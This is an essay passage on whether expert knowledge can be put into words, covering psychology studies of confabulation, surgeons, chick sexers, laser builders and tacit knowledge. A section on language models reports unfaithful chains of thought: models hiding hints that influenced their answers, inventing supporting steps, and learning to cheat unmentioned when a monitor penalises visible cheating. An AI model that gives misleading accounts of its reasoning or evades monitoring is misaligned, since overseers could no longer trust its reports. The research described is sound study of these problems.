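The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that some decisions of advanced AI systems have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. A neural network may base a decision on billions of numbers. An explanation that reports them all is just a copy of the network and doesn't help anyone understand the decision. Leaving some out makes the explanation easier to follow but, according to Yampolskiy, no longer accurate.

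His example is a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a loan. It could explain its decision by naming the one or two facts that mattered most. But the other 98 also contributed, and a network that considered only the top two might have decided differently.

Yampolskiy's argument assumes that an explanation must be "100% accurate", and it counts leaving out anything that contributed as an inaccuracy. Suppose the bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved the same application with £3,000 more income. That explanation mentions one fact out of a hundred. The bank can check it by changing that number and running the network again, and if the network approves the application, the explanation is entirely true. It is still incomplete, and wouldn't help anyone predict the decision on a different applicant. A short explanation can therefore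 be perfectly accurate if accuracy means truth. Yampolskiy's conclusion follows easily for any large network if accuracy means completeness, but then it also applies to most human expertise. He accepts this, and notes that people can't explain how they recognise faces.

His supporting arguments don't establish the premise. He cites a theorem that no method can shorten every possible string of symbols without losing information, but this doesn't show that any particular network's decisions can't be shortened. He also compares decisions to mathematical statements, some of which are true but unprovable. But any decision a machine has actually reached came from a finite series of steps, even if nobody can prove that the decision was the best one.

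Yampolskiy expects that people would also be unable to understand concepts that require an IQ of about 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores describe how people compare with one another. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, so rare that we would expect nobody among eight billion people to reach it, regardless of how much people could understand.

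Yampolskiy concedes that people with infinite time would theoretically be in the same class of machine as a superintelligence, which is very close to Deutsch's starting point. Deutsch treats the shortage of time and memory as something technology can fix, whereas Yampolskiy thinks it is effectively an absolute limit for humans as they are.

### What measurement can decide

No experiment can settle whether some truth is beyond the understanding of every possible human with every possible tool. Deutsch told Patel that his own view is a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong. His opponents have a similar problem, because to give an example of a Chomskyan mystery they would have to describe a thought that nobody can think.

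But researchers can measure how much accuracy an explanation loses as it gets shorter. They could give some people one page about the loan network and others ten, then ask both groups to predict its decisions on new applicants. If one page is enough to predict 95% of the decisions, the network is largely explicable for most purposes. Yampolskiy also warns that an AI limited to decisions it could explain would make worse ones. Engineers could test how much worse by having a chess program play against a version of itself that makes only moves whose justification club players can follow.

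Researchers can also measure the effect of study time. If learners' scores keep rising with each extra month, however slowly, the obstacle is time, and researchers can estimate how many months it would take to reach a useful level. If the scores level off for every learner under every teaching method anyone has tried, that is some evidence of a limit, although a better explanation might start them rising again. Either experiment needs an explanation to give the learners, and the easiest way to get one is to ask whoever has the knowledge.

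## Asking the expert, human or AI, to explain

Experts usually have an answer when asked how they did something. The answer may be a memory of what they did, or a sensible guess that feels like a memory. They can be equally confident either way, so a learner who believes every explanation will sometimes study the wrong thing.

### Plausible reasons and real ones

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

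Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their own behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as they would for a stranger, rather than by remembering the cause. Someone might say they preferred a pair of stockings for its finer weave, but not for the pair's position on the table, because position isn't a plausible reason. If this is right, people's explanations will be correct only when the plausible cause is also the real one, and outsiders should be able to explain the behaviour just as well.

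Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested both predictions in an experiment. They gave women a file on an applicant for a counselling job and varied five facts, including whether the applicant had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her intelligence, flexibility and sympathy for clients, and how much they liked her. They then estimated how each fact had influenced each rating. The experimenters could work out the actual influence by comparing the ratings of readers who had seen a fact with those of readers who had not. A group of outsiders, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgements.

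For intelligence, the readers' estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual influences, where 1 is the highest possible, and the outsiders' guesses scored 0.98. Both groups could have relied on the common knowledge that good academic results make a person seem intelligent, so the readers' accuracy does not demonstrate self-knowledge. For the other three ratings, the readers' correlations were between −0.31 and 0.14, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate explanation is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

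Each correlation in the experiment rests on just five facts and on averages across readers, so the experiment could have missed a reader who correctly identified an influence peculiar to her. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the readers did have some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their work shows that a fluent and confident explanation can be false, but not how often people are wrong in general. Polanyi had said that we know more than we can tell, and Nisbett and Wilson added that we sometimes give explanations without the knowledge to support them.

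### What people can report while they work

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that most of these experiments had asked people for information they never had in mind. In their theory, people can put into words whatever is in working memory, the small store of items they are attending to at the moment. Later they can report only what they still remember of it, and they have to guess at anything they never attended to.

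Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in their head might say "340, and 68, so 408". They can report the 340 and the 68 because they had to hold those numbers in mind to add them, but they can't report how they remembered that 4 times 7 is 28, because only the result came to mind.

According to this theory, the best method is to have people think aloud as they work. The next best is to ask them, straight afterwards, what they remember thinking on that occasion. Asking why they behaved as they did invites them to theorise. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, an interviewer asked people why they had accepted stronger electric shocks than average. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that the participants could not answer from memory, because they had not been comparing themselves with the others when they took the shocks.

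Both sides discussed a puzzle that the psychologist Norman Maier set in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and the task was to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people also saw a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited it rather than the real one.

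Ericsson and Simon noticed that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step had mentioned the hint. The people who failed to mention it said the solution came to them all at once. This fits the theory, because a thought that leads immediately to the next may be gone from working memory before the person can report it. Those who credited the useless hint were presumably guessing.

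Reports made during a task can be extremely accurate. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated the rule they were following before they placed a card, and the placement contradicted the rule on only 11 of 34,408 trials. But this task is close to an ideal case, since people had to keep the simple rule in mind to use it. On harder tasks, people tend to fall silent just when the thinking becomes difficult. A transcript of someone thinking aloud is therefore better at showing which steps they took than at ruling out others.

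### Why practice hides the steps

A beginner carries out a task one step at a time and holds each result in working memory to use in the next step. With practice the steps merge, and only the final result comes to mind. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program. Before compilation, the computer translates and runs the program piece by piece, and someone can stop it to inspect the intermediate results. The compiled program typically runs about ten times as fast, but it is less flexible and its intermediate results are harder to see.

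In a 1966 experiment, people learned pairs of items and often reported connecting the two through a third item they had learned earlier. People who practised the list for ten more rounds after mastering it reported fewer of these connections. They knew the pairs at least as well as before but could say less about how they got from one item to the other.

Ericsson and Simon mention studies in which chess grandmasters thought aloud about their next move and tended not to say what had made them recognise a move as a candidate. A strong club player who learned the relevant pattern last year might explain it better, because they needed the intermediate steps more recently.

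### How much surgeons leave out

Surgery is well suited to measuring these omissions because operations have identifiable steps and surgeons regularly teach them. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as they could. An interviewer then used a method called cognitive task analysis, questioning each surgeon in detail about the decisions involved. The researchers compiled a list of 26 steps and 16 decisions from the interviews and counted how many each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

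The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61% of the steps, explained how to carry out 50% of them, and mentioned 43% of the decisions. The other two explained how to carry out 30% and 26% of the steps and mentioned 25% and 38% of the decisions.

These figures probably exaggerate how much the surgeons could not say. One decision on the list is which kind of snare to use to remove a growth, and a surgeon whose patient had no growths would have had little reason to mention it. The list also came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so at least one of them could put each item into words when asked the right question. So most of what they left out was not tacit in the strong sense that nobody could state it.

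*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar study of cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open the airway through the front of the neck. This time three more surgeons helped establish the full list of 46 steps. In the interviews, the original three described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after detailed questions. The missing third may include knowledge they could not express, or steps they perform differently from their colleagues. While teaching, they had left out an average of 73% of the decisions, although the list contained only five.

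In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues found that surgeons who described an emergency repair of the thigh's main artery from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions, though there were only four surgeons in that group. Yates, Feldon and Clark state as a general rule in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* that experts leave out about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task.

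Studies this small cannot support such a precise rule. Yeung, McMillan and colleagues (2017) asked surgeons about basic skills and found that each left out 27% to 40% of the steps on average. That count covers all steps, not only decisions, so the two figures may be compatible. For each skill, the three surgeons had only 30% to 48% of the steps in common. When experts differ this much, each will appear to omit many steps when compared with a list that combines their answers.

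The omissions seem to matter to learners. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011), trainees who learned cricothyrotomy from a fuller list averaged 17.75 out of 19 when they performed it on a model, compared with 15.14 for those who had the usual lesson. However, the two groups also had different instructors.

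Experts may also describe steps they did not take. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, had psychology researchers design a simulated experiment, analyse the data and explain how they were solving the problems. Despite their training in how minds work, their explanations were largely inaccurate, and inaccurate statements were more frequent where the thinking was more abstract.

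### How a language model explained its own arithmetic

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude language models added 36 and 59. One series of calculations inside the network produced a total of about 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to establish that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

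Almost anyone could have given that explanation without knowing anything about the model, so it fails the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed. The model probably learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe how they add, while its own method developed separately during training. The school method is correct and worth teaching, but someone hoping to find a new technique for mental arithmetic would not have found one by asking the model, even though it was using one.

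### Whether models can report their internal states

One wrong explanation doesn't show that models have no access to what happens inside them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets four conditions for calling a model's report introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have worked it out by reading its own earlier output. The report must also involve some internal representation of the state itself, so a model that writes "love" because its network is already inclined to produce that word doesn't meet this last condition by having the inclination alone.

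Researchers use concept injection to test whether a language model can detect changes in its own internal activity. They find the activity pattern associated with a concept, add it to the network while the model is working on something else, and ask the model whether it detects anything unusual. Large models sometimes do. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes experiments that changed a model's internal activity but not the visible text. The model's reports changed with the activity, so it can't have been relying on the text alone.

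Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel are more sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They re-examined an experiment in which models had learned to predict labels based on their own internal states. Simple programs that saw only the input text predicted the labels equally well, just as the outsiders had matched the readers of the job file. They also found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from tampering with the input, so a model may detect that something is odd without knowing that the oddity is internal.

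*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026) reports an even clearer gap between having a state and reporting it. Researchers injected a pattern of activity associated with pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name it without error. But when they asked a model without this training about the state in various ways, it reported the state no more often than in matched control conditions, except in one case, where it did so 2.2 percentage points more often.

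Some evidence does suggest that models have self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and found that a model could predict itself better than another model could. Nisbett and Wilson asked for this kind of advantage over outsiders. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the overall results mixed. Even the successes fall far short of what a learner needs, because a model that can report an injected concept, or predict which of two options it would choose, may still be unable to explain how it solves a problem.

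### Whether written reasoning shows how a model reached its answer

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This resembles thinking aloud, which Ericsson and Simon preferred to explanations given later. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

An AI's explanation often leaves out what influenced its answer. In a 2023 experiment that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes, Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer always came first. On a new question, the models tended to favour the first option, then justified it without mentioning its position, much like the people who chose the stockings on the right. In other experiments, Chen and colleagues planted hints about the answer in the question. The models used the hints but acknowledged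 them in only a minority of cases.

Models also often keep writing out their reasoning long after their answer has stopped changing, according to evidence mentioned in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts that Anthropic researchers examined the network of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and found cases in which it started from an answer it had been given and made up plausible steps to support it.

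Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each word, so on a long problem it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with pencil and paper. If the model can solve the problem without notes, the written steps may have played no part in the answer. Larger models can do more without writing anything down, which may be why some experiments have found their written reasoning to be less faithful.

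Training can make a model's stated reasoning less informative even as it looks more honest. Researchers have found in experiments that when a second model reads the reasoning and penalises any sign of cheating, too much of this pressure can teach the first model to cheat without mentioning it.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Models and people both give plausible explanations that miss the real cause, and both are more reliable when reporting intermediate results that they had to store and use. But an interviewer who doubts a surgeon's explanation can only ask again or watch another operation, while researchers with access to a model can record all its internal activity, change part of it and rerun the same problem from the same starting point. That is how they discovered the unusual method of addition.

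Researchers who can see a model's internal states can use them to check its written reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the content of these states with what the model has written at each stage, on the hypothesis that the two develop differently when the reasoning is unfaithful. Such methods depend on interpreting the internal states correctly, which is difficult. Most people who use a commercial model can see only its text.

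Questioning may recover less from a model than from a human expert. Surgeons usually learned their steps one at a time, so good questions may help them recall what they once knew explicitly. Training adjusts a network's parameters gradually, and the network may never have represented its method as a series of steps in words, in which case questioning can't recover such a description.

Some machines can't explain their choices. Stockfish gives moves and scores, and a chatbot that explains them in English is guessing at how another program produced them.

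### Signs that an explanation was made up afterwards

A simple way to check an expert's explanation is to describe the case to competent people who didn't see the decision and ask them to guess the reasons for it. If they give the same explanation, it may still be true, but hearing it from the expert adds little to what anyone would have assumed.

When people explain their thinking, particular details are more convincing than general principles. Ericsson and Simon say that a person who merely agrees that they broke a problem into smaller goals has given weak evidence of doing so. The evidence is much better if the person immediately names the goals and their moves fit them. Similarly, a chess player who says "I looked at the knight move first, but then I saw the check" is more likely to be remembering the game in question than one who says "I wanted to control the centre", which could describe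 thousands of games.

An explanation also deserves more suspicion if the expert gives it days later rather than straight away, or in reply to "why did you do that?" rather than "what were you thinking just then?" A questioner can also test the expert by suggesting a cause that can't have had any effect, like Maier's useless hint. An expert who accepts it is probably judging it by how plausible it sounds.

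One way to test an explanation is to change whatever it called decisive and see whether the decision changes, as with the knight move and the rejected loan. Invented cases make this possible with a doctor, and *Position* (2026) describes the same test for written reasoning in language models. The questioner should also change things the explanation left out, such as the order of the options, which would have exposed the real influence on both the stocking choices and the multiple-choice answers. A single unchanged decision doesn't prove the explanation false, because the person or model may have had two reasons, each sufficient on its own.

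One can also cut a language model's written reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used that part of the text, or it may have corrected the mistake.

An explanation can pass all these checks and still be incomplete. In a 1970s experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people learned to sort items and wrote down the rules they were using. A week later they sorted the items again from their written rules, and so did people who had never seen the task. The learners' second sorting matched the newcomers' sorting more closely than it matched their own first one. The learners had evidently known something they didn't write down, though the differences were small and the rules averaged only about eight words. The same check works for any expert's explanation: give it to a newcomer and compare the newcomer's decisions on new cases with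 the expert's. If the newcomer does worse, and further questions don't close the gap, methods that don't rely on the expert's own account are worth trying.

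## Recovering knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Egg producers have no use for male chicks, but a cockerel's comb appears only about a month after hatching. Hatcheries therefore employ people who can sex a chick when it is a few hours old. They squeeze open its rear and look at the bead, a bump the size of a pinhead, for about half a second. A professional can sort 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98% of them right. Yet *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide and simply see that the chick is male or female.

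Two psychologists described much of the skill of chick sexing on one sheet of paper, even though it seems as tacit as any skill could be.

### Teaching novices to sex chicks in a minute

For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in fifty years. Biederman had puzzled on and off for almost two decades over 18 published pictures of chicks' genitals, unable to work out how males differed from females. The researchers asked Carlson to circle the part of each picture that mattered. They then compared the circled areas and noticed that the genital bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or hollow in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of this difference, and he agreed it was the right one. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

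The researchers explained this on a sheet that took about a minute to read. People with no experience of chick sexing sorted the 18 pictures, read the sheet, and sorted the pictures again in a different order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. Another 16 people sorted the pictures twice without reading the sheet, and their accuracy fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, who had done the job full-time for an average of 24 years, scored 72%.

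This doesn't mean that the novices had become better than the professionals, because the pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types and the professionals had never worked from pictures. They were used to live chicks, where they can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. After the novices' minute of reading, the correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82, so the novices now tended to find the same pictures hard as the professionals did.

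The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers found their rule in the same 18 pictures they used for the test, so we don't know how well it works on others. The people who read the sheet and those who didn't came from different universities. Nobody had to handle a chick, and Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their trainees could match professionals at work, which also requires manual skill.

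The novices were also well short of the commercial standard. If each type of chick had appeared as often as it does in real flocks, they would have scored about 90%. In the 1960s one hatchery paid sexers 1 cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. On those terms, a sexer as accurate as the novices would lose about $27 on every thousand birds, and would need to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. The professionals said they took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% and two to six years to reach their best. The sheet might save a trainee much of the first few months, but probably not the years spent learning rare types.

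### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins classifies tacit knowledge by what keeps people from stating it. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he describes relational tacit knowledge as "tacit for no deep reason". The expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the learner needs to hear. The shape of the bead seems to have been knowledge of this kind, since none of the professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram of it during their training. To teach relational knowledge, someone has to ask the right question or watch the expert closely, and then write down what they learn.

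Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as a cyclist's balance or a chick sexer's grip. Collins thinks science can explain it in principle. An explanation may help a coach choose exercises, but the learner will still have to practise.

Collective tacit knowledge depends on the conventions of a social group. Machines can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins argues that they can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. A martial artist could win a fight by hitting the opponent with a baseball bat, but other martial artists would not accept that as a proper move. People learn these conventions by spending time in the group. Collins says that nobody can make this knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", but allows that a genius may explain it tomorrow.

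*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case that seems to involve knowledge experts cannot put into words. Food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner (2013) argues that Collins confuses the collective with the social. Evidence that people learn something by interacting with one another doesn't show that the group, rather than each member, possesses it. If Turner is right, an observer who studied enough members might be able to write the knowledge down. Until someone does, learners still need to spend time with the group, whether Turner or Collins is right.

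This classification helps us judge claims about machines. A chess program can win without collective knowledge because the rules determine the winner, but a program that reviews academic papers or writes jokes succeeds only if it meets its readers' standards.

### Why nobody could build the laser from a description

Collins points out that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the learner. Someone who fails to learn a skill from a description therefore can't tell which kind is missing. His study of laser builders shows how hard it can be to tell.

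Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a powerful new gas laser, the TEA laser. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how seven British laboratories tried to build one. It was easy to tell whether a laser worked, because its beam could make a wall smoke. Nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed.

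Scientists withheld some of the knowledge deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done something but never enough to let anyone else do it. Scientists at the British universities saw the other universities as competitors. They answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one claimed to have always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

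But the experts also left out details they didn't know were important. Collins gives an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Anyone who had visited a working laser would have seen a metal frame holding a large capacitor close to the top electrode. Someone who had only a circuit diagram would naturally put this heavy component on the bench and connect it with a longer wire. The laser would not work because the longer wire had too much inductance, meaning it resisted rapid changes in the current. In 1971 builders learned to keep that wire short by visiting another laboratory, but they can now learn this from a single sentence.

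The experts could also be wrong about what was essential. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that builders had to machine them very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

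In 1974 Collins used the laser to illustrate his view that all knowledge includes tacit rules that "may be impossible to formulate in principle". He later decided that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge had been relational, meaning that it could have been stated but had not been. The failures to build lasers from articles fit both interpretations, so they showed that the existing articles were inadequate but were not good evidence that the missing knowledge was impossible to state.

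*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a similar case, in which physicists spent years trying to repeat Russian measurements of how well sapphire sustains a vibration. Personal contact was again important, but Collins suggests that adding a little more information to written reports would make such results easier to reproduce.

### Could people forget how to build nuclear weapons?

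In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), Mackenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could uninvent nuclear weapons, partly because people could lose the practical skills needed to build them. Losing those skills would not uninvent the weapons if documents contained everything a new designer needed.

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The argument that such knowledge can be lost requires only that it has not been formulated. If the last experienced bomb designers retire before anyone has written down what they know, the knowledge disappears whether or not they could have stated it. The fact that a skill can be lost therefore doesn't show that nobody could have put it into words.

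An experiment in the 1960s suggests that people can learn more from print than one might expect. The Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, as Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts. But they were already trained as physicists, and the experiment required only a credible design, not a weapon, so it did not test the practical skills that Mackenzie and Spinardi thought people could lose. The unsuccessful laser builders also had a design, and had built a device that looked like a laser.

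### What the failure of expert systems proves

The difficulty of turning specialists' answers into rules for expert systems became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. The answers are often incomplete, and Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* that analysing and organising them takes a great deal of work.

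The bottleneck shows only that interviews are a slow and incomplete way to collect knowledge. It does not show that decades of such effort failed because the task is impossible in principle, as Cheng thinks. An engineer who had interviewed chick sexers might have heard that they just see the answer, or might have begun a long list of types, because the sexers said they matched chicks to types. Either way, the engineer could have missed the simple difference in the shape of the bead, which Biederman and Shiffrar found by comparing pictures.

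The success of language models shows that training on examples can give a machine knowledge that nobody had managed to program into it as rules. It also leaves open whether that knowledge can be stated as rules, because someone could still look for them in the trained machine or in the examples.

### Four ways to recover or pass on the knowledge

Structured task analysis recovered many of the steps that surgeons had left out. It works well when the expert can answer a question that nobody had thought to ask. The analyst then sets out the answers as a decision tree or a list of rules. The researchers needed even less from Carlson, who only had to point to the right place. The same approach could work on a machine. If a chess program's score changes sharply when one pawn moves, a coach knows where to look, even though the score doesn't explain why the pawn matters.

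Through apprenticeship, experts can pass on knowledge without putting it into words. Trainee chick sexers sorted live birds, and experts checked their choices. When experts disagreed about a chick, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs, which could reveal experts' mistakes as well as trainees'. Apprenticeship takes a lot of experts' time, and it can pass on their mistakes. For example, an apprentice in the laboratory that insisted on precise electrodes would have learned to machine them precisely.

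Well-chosen examples can shorten an apprenticeship. One difficult form of the male bead occurs in about 0.6% of males, so a trainee who sorted 1,000 chicks an hour would see it only about three times an hour. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested an album that put the rare types side by side, though they didn't test one. Examples also help more when someone points out the relevant contrast. The researchers gave drawings of seven tanks, four from NATO countries and three from the Warsaw Pact, with the rule that a completely curved rear to the turret means a Warsaw Pact tank. A reader can use the rule immediately, though few people who had seen such tanks on television would have found it. Other distinctions are much harder to learn, such as telling two of the tanks from the rest by looking for either six wheels and a curved hatch cover or five wheels and a straight one.

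Finally, a computer can look for the pattern in records of what experts did, so the experts don't have to explain themselves. Language models can also state what they find in ordinary English.

### When a language model explains the experts

Cho and colleagues tested this method on maths tutoring. Their data came from conversations in which a primary-school pupil made a mistake, each paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. They showed 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, explaining the concept and asking questions that lead the pupil to find the mistake.

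The rival advice came from earlier interviews with four expert tutors. It had three steps, each with a menu of options: inferring the type of error, choosing a strategy and identifying the intention behind it.

People who had never tutored maths read either one set of advice or none, then replied to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o marked each reply out of 10 for how useful and how caring it was, and the researchers compared the average with the mark for an expert's reply to the same mistake.

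| Advice the novices read | Average mark compared with the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 lower |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 lower |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 0.48 lower |
| Eight steps GPT-4o wrote after seeing conversations | 0.09 higher |

Each of these groups had 85 to 99 people. The novices who read the eight steps did significantly better than every other group. The third row suggests that the model needed information about what the experts had done.

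However, the novices' advantage over the group that read the experts' own advice was mainly in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60% of the novices' replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". Experts can say that a tutor should begin with encouragement, and the interview-based advice mentioned it, but only as one option among about ten. The novices may have done better because eight plain instructions are easier to follow than three menus of options, not because the model had found something the experts couldn't express.

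The marks are also a doubtful measure of expertise. In another part of the study, GPT-4o followed its own eight steps and scored 0.68 points higher than the experts whose replies it had learned from. It may have become a better tutor than they were, or the marking may reward a style that the model tends to use. Experienced tutors' rankings of replies had a correlation with the model's of 0.79 for caring, but only 0.54 for usefulness. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more or whether the novices remembered the advice later.

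So the title's claim is stronger than the evidence. But the experiment does show that a model can turn records of behaviour into advice that beginners can follow at once. When the researchers repeated the first part of the study with a much weaker model, its advice did not improve the replies, so today's stronger models may well do better than GPT-4o did.

### How much of a shared taste can anyone write down?

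Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's judgement remains unexplained after a thorough search for written criteria. They gathered 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as votes for jokes and decisions to accept academic papers, and set up 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. For each task they built three predictors. The simplest used only checks that a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. The second added written criteria, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles, and used a language model to score how well each text met them. The most powerful was a neural network trained directly on the texts and judgements, so it could also use patterns that nobody had named.

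Spangher and colleagues scored each predictor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. For short stories on a Reddit forum, the predictor with written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained network scored 0.792. The written criteria therefore achieved 0.165 of the network's 0.292 improvement over guessing, or about 57%. They call the rest the articulability gap.

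Criteria could capture an estimated 85% or more of what was predictable about judgements in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Jokes were easier to explain than expected, with criteria capturing about 85% of what was predictable about votes on a joke forum. The figure was only 58% for how often other researchers cite a paper. The share that criteria missed tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgement (a correlation of 0.46), which would be expected if some of it were Collins's collective knowledge.

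The gap does not seem to come from having too few criteria. When the researchers increased the number for the Reddit stories from 8 to 144, the score rose only from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that adding more would raise it only to 0.668. Better wording and stronger judges did not close the gap either.

Even so, words may be able to express the knowledge behind the gap. Two people who examined texts with large gaps often found them novel, clear or surprising. The trained network had seen thousands of stories from the forum, so it could have learned which ideas were fresh there. A judge given a single story and the word "novel" lacks that experience, but an editor who had read the forum for years might apply the same word far more accurately. Spangher and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the gap is tacit knowledge, and they didn't try to teach anyone. People learn what a field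 values by reading what it accepts and rewards, so a large gap is a reason to supplement written criteria with many examples.

### Does continuous coupling make knowledge impossible to state?

If Cheng is right, no number of criteria could close such a gap completely. Cheng thinks the obstacle is the continuous coupling of tacit knowledge rather than its amount. Coupling here means that the quantities in a skill like Cook Ding's butchery depend on one another. Cheng compares describing such a skill to copying an oil painting in mosaic tiles, which never becomes the painting however small the tiles are. On this view, the learner has to practise until the skill arrives as a sudden insight, which Chinese tradition calls *wu*.

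Chick sexing is a good test of this argument because it is a human skill that many experts say they can't explain. The shape of a bead varies continuously, and in the rare types the feature that matters depends on other features. A sheet of instructions closed more than half of the gap between novices' first score and a perfect one. It should have helped very little if this continuous coupling made such knowledge impossible to put into words.

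The sheet worked because it only had to direct people's attention to a difference they could already see, not reproduce the shape of the bead in words. Biederman and Shiffrar told people to look for a bead that was round "like a ball or watermelon", which was precise enough even though, as Cheng remarks, no geometric concept precisely describes the shape of a watermelon. It also helped that there were only two possible answers, because a description can leave out any detail that wouldn't change the answer.

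Cheng's argument is more plausible for the sexer's hands. The sexer squeezes, sees the bead change and adjusts the pressure, so what the fingers do and what the eyes see depend on each other. This is much closer to Cook Ding's situation, and Biederman and Shiffrar didn't test whether written instructions could teach it. But trainees do learn it by practising on live chicks, whether or not it can be put into writing.

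The rare types are difficult for another reason, which is their number. Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that experts recognise each of them by features that matter only for that type. A sentence and a picture might be enough to explain any one type, but one sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand. Someone could then write a complete guide, but it would be very hard to learn.

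## Estimating how much a human learner can take in

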